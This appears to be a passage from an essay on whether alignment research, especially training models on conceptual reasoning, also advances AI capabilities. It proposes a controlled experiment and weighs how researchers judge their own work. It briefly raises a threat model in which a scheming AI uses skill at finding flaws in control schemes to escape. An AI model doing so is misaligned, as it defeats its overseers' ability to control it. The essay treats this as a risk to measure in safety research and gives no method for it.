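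But the researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI take power and that companies aren't trying to teach. One is finding flaws in the schemes people use to control untrusted AI. A safety researcher might want an AI to have this skill so that the flaws can be fixed, but a scheming AI could use it to escape. Because so few people are working on it, a small project could do a lot of good, which is the usual argument for funding neglected safety work, but it could also do a lot of harm.

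### How to test it

The published scores don't settle the argument. Cooper and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, so ordinary development is already improving conceptual reasoning. This fits the forum writer's view that the two kinds of research share obstacles. But at three companies, the best model on many outside benchmarks wasn't the best on the index, so conceptual reasoning may be at least partly separate from general capability.

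*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* raises the possibility that training on mathematics and code damages philosophical ability. If it does, a model could get better at capabilities research while getting worse at the conceptual side of alignment, and it would be hard to argue that the same thing limits both.

A controlled experiment could measure the overlap directly. Researchers would train one copy of a model on conceptual arguments, give a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated material, and leave a third alone. They would then test all three on new conceptual problems, on AI research tasks and on finding flaws in control schemes. The unrelated training is needed because any extra training might improve a model a little.

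The results would be easiest to compare in units of time. If the conceptual training improved the model's conceptual reasoning by six months' worth of ordinary progress and its AI research by two days' worth, the forum writer's worry about shared skills would look minor. If AI research improved by four months' worth, the worry would look serious. In either case, a large improvement in finding flaws in control schemes could make the project a bad idea.

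Another team would also need to try the training method on AI research tasks, because companies might copy the method even if the philosophy data didn't improve performance on those tasks. The researchers would also need to check whether the model with conceptual training gets better at real alignment work, such as telling strong research proposals from weak ones, because a better score on decision theory puzzles is not by itself progress in safety. The whole experiment would have to use models close to the best available, since the evidence that narrow training has only narrow effects comes mainly from smaller scales.

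Neither side of the dispute cited an experiment like this. *Define measure and improve reasoning qualities* objects that advocates of better reasoning haven't explained why it would help safety more than it helps a misaligned AI. Those who want to do the training should be the ones to run the experiment, and they should decide beforehand what they would publish, because a bad result would also show how to improve capabilities.

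### Spectrums, directions and failures

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* notes that most research has implications for both safety and capabilities, whatever its label. Placing projects on a spectrum from pure safety to pure capabilities shows only the proportions of the two. A project that produces 5 units of each sits at the same point as one that produces 0.005 of each, although its effects are a thousand times larger. The spectrum also doesn't show whether the safety work is the serial kind that Soares thought was in short supply.

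A list of effects, or *vector*, keeps this information. For the conceptual training, the list might include its effects on alignment research, capabilities research, finding flaws in control schemes and the date of advanced AI. A commenter on the negative-tax article came close to this idea by describing an "oblique angle" between alignment and capabilities. If safety and capabilities are directions separated by an angle θ, a project that moves one unit in the safety direction also moves

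cos θ

units in the capabilities direction. At 90 degrees it has no effect on capabilities, and at 60 degrees it advances them by half a unit. Beyond 90 degrees it reduces them, which is an alignment tax. North and north-east are different directions, but anyone who walks north-east also ends up further north.

The angle varies from project to project, so it has to be worked out for each one. A list of effects also isn't enough to decide whether a project is worth doing, because someone still has to judge how much each effect matters. Ngo and Marks could agree on every number in the list for RLHF and still disagree about whether the work was worth doing, but they would then know that they disagreed about how much the effects matter.

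Christiano argued that RLHF research isn't automatically alignment research, and suggested a more practical test. Researchers should justify each project by arguing that it helps address an important failure, such as models that know something but don't tell us, or tasks on which people can't recognise a right answer. WebGPT fairly clearly fails this test, because a browser helps a model that doesn't know the facts but does little about a model that knows them and says something false. One commenter, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time, recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good one.

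Naming a failure doesn't show a project's side effects, though, or whether someone else would have fixed the failure anyway. Another forum writer proposed asking whether the work has a real chance of reducing existential risk, including through its effect on timing, and whether it already gets enough reward from markets, governments or social status. With those two questions added, the test covers most of what the differential test was supposed to cover, without requiring anyone to classify the work as safety or capabilities.

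Ngo's own rough scheme sorts work by how directly it addresses the hard parts of alignment. MIRI's theoretical research aimed at them directly. Christiano's work on RLHF was supposed to make such research possible later, and Amodei's larger models were supposed to make work like Christiano's possible. Each extra step is another chance for the plan to fail. If a plan has three steps and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the plan has a one-in-eight chance of success, but any boost to capabilities may come with the first step.

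### Who judges the judges?

All these tests require estimates of future benefits, often made by people who want to continue the work. A comment under *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet. Someone can therefore reach any conclusion, and will usually want to conclude that their own research is good. A longer list of effects may make this worse by giving them more numbers to adjust.

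Researchers also have an incentive to judge their work safe to pursue, because people rarely get credit for research they decided not to do. Jan Kulveit recalls that in early 2023 his research group in Prague saw several easy ways to make language models better at acting as agents. The group wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. He thinks it might have become richer and more famous if it had pursued them, but instead it had trouble keeping staff and finding money.

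Ngo compares arguments about a project's marginal effect to a plan to buy into a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. The plan could work, but people overestimate their ability to carry it out, and their money makes the bubble bigger. He wants the alignment community to treat appeals to hypothetical alternatives as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. One commenter replied that reasoning about alternatives is difficult but has no good substitute. A strict rule would exclude many worthwhile projects.

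The commenter's argument is stronger. A community that stopped asking what would have happened without a project would have no way to tell useful work from useless work. Ngo's own rules can also be abused in the same way. He recommends choosing as if on behalf of many other people, which he expects would keep more people out of reckless companies. But someone else in the discussion reasoned that if everyone who worries about AI risk left those companies, the people still building AI would be the ones who worried least, which turns the same rule into an argument for staying.

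Ngo's more useful suggestion is that people say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. This doesn't require anyone to judge their motives. We know that Christiano was wrong about when debate would start working because he said what he had expected. If the WebGPT team had stated in advance how much browsing would improve a model's honesty, and on which questions, others could have checked that too. Motivated reasoning can distort any of these tests, but it is easier to catch when a claim includes a specific failure, measurement and date.

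It is much harder to catch in claims about the distant future, because we can't measure the outcomes in time. The best available check may be whether people act as their stated reasons would require. Marks said that if he'd be happy for every AI developer to have his research, that is a good sign that he isn't doing it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. He acknowledged that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work reveals details of Anthropic's training methods or makes its models more valuable, and that this may be a bad sign.
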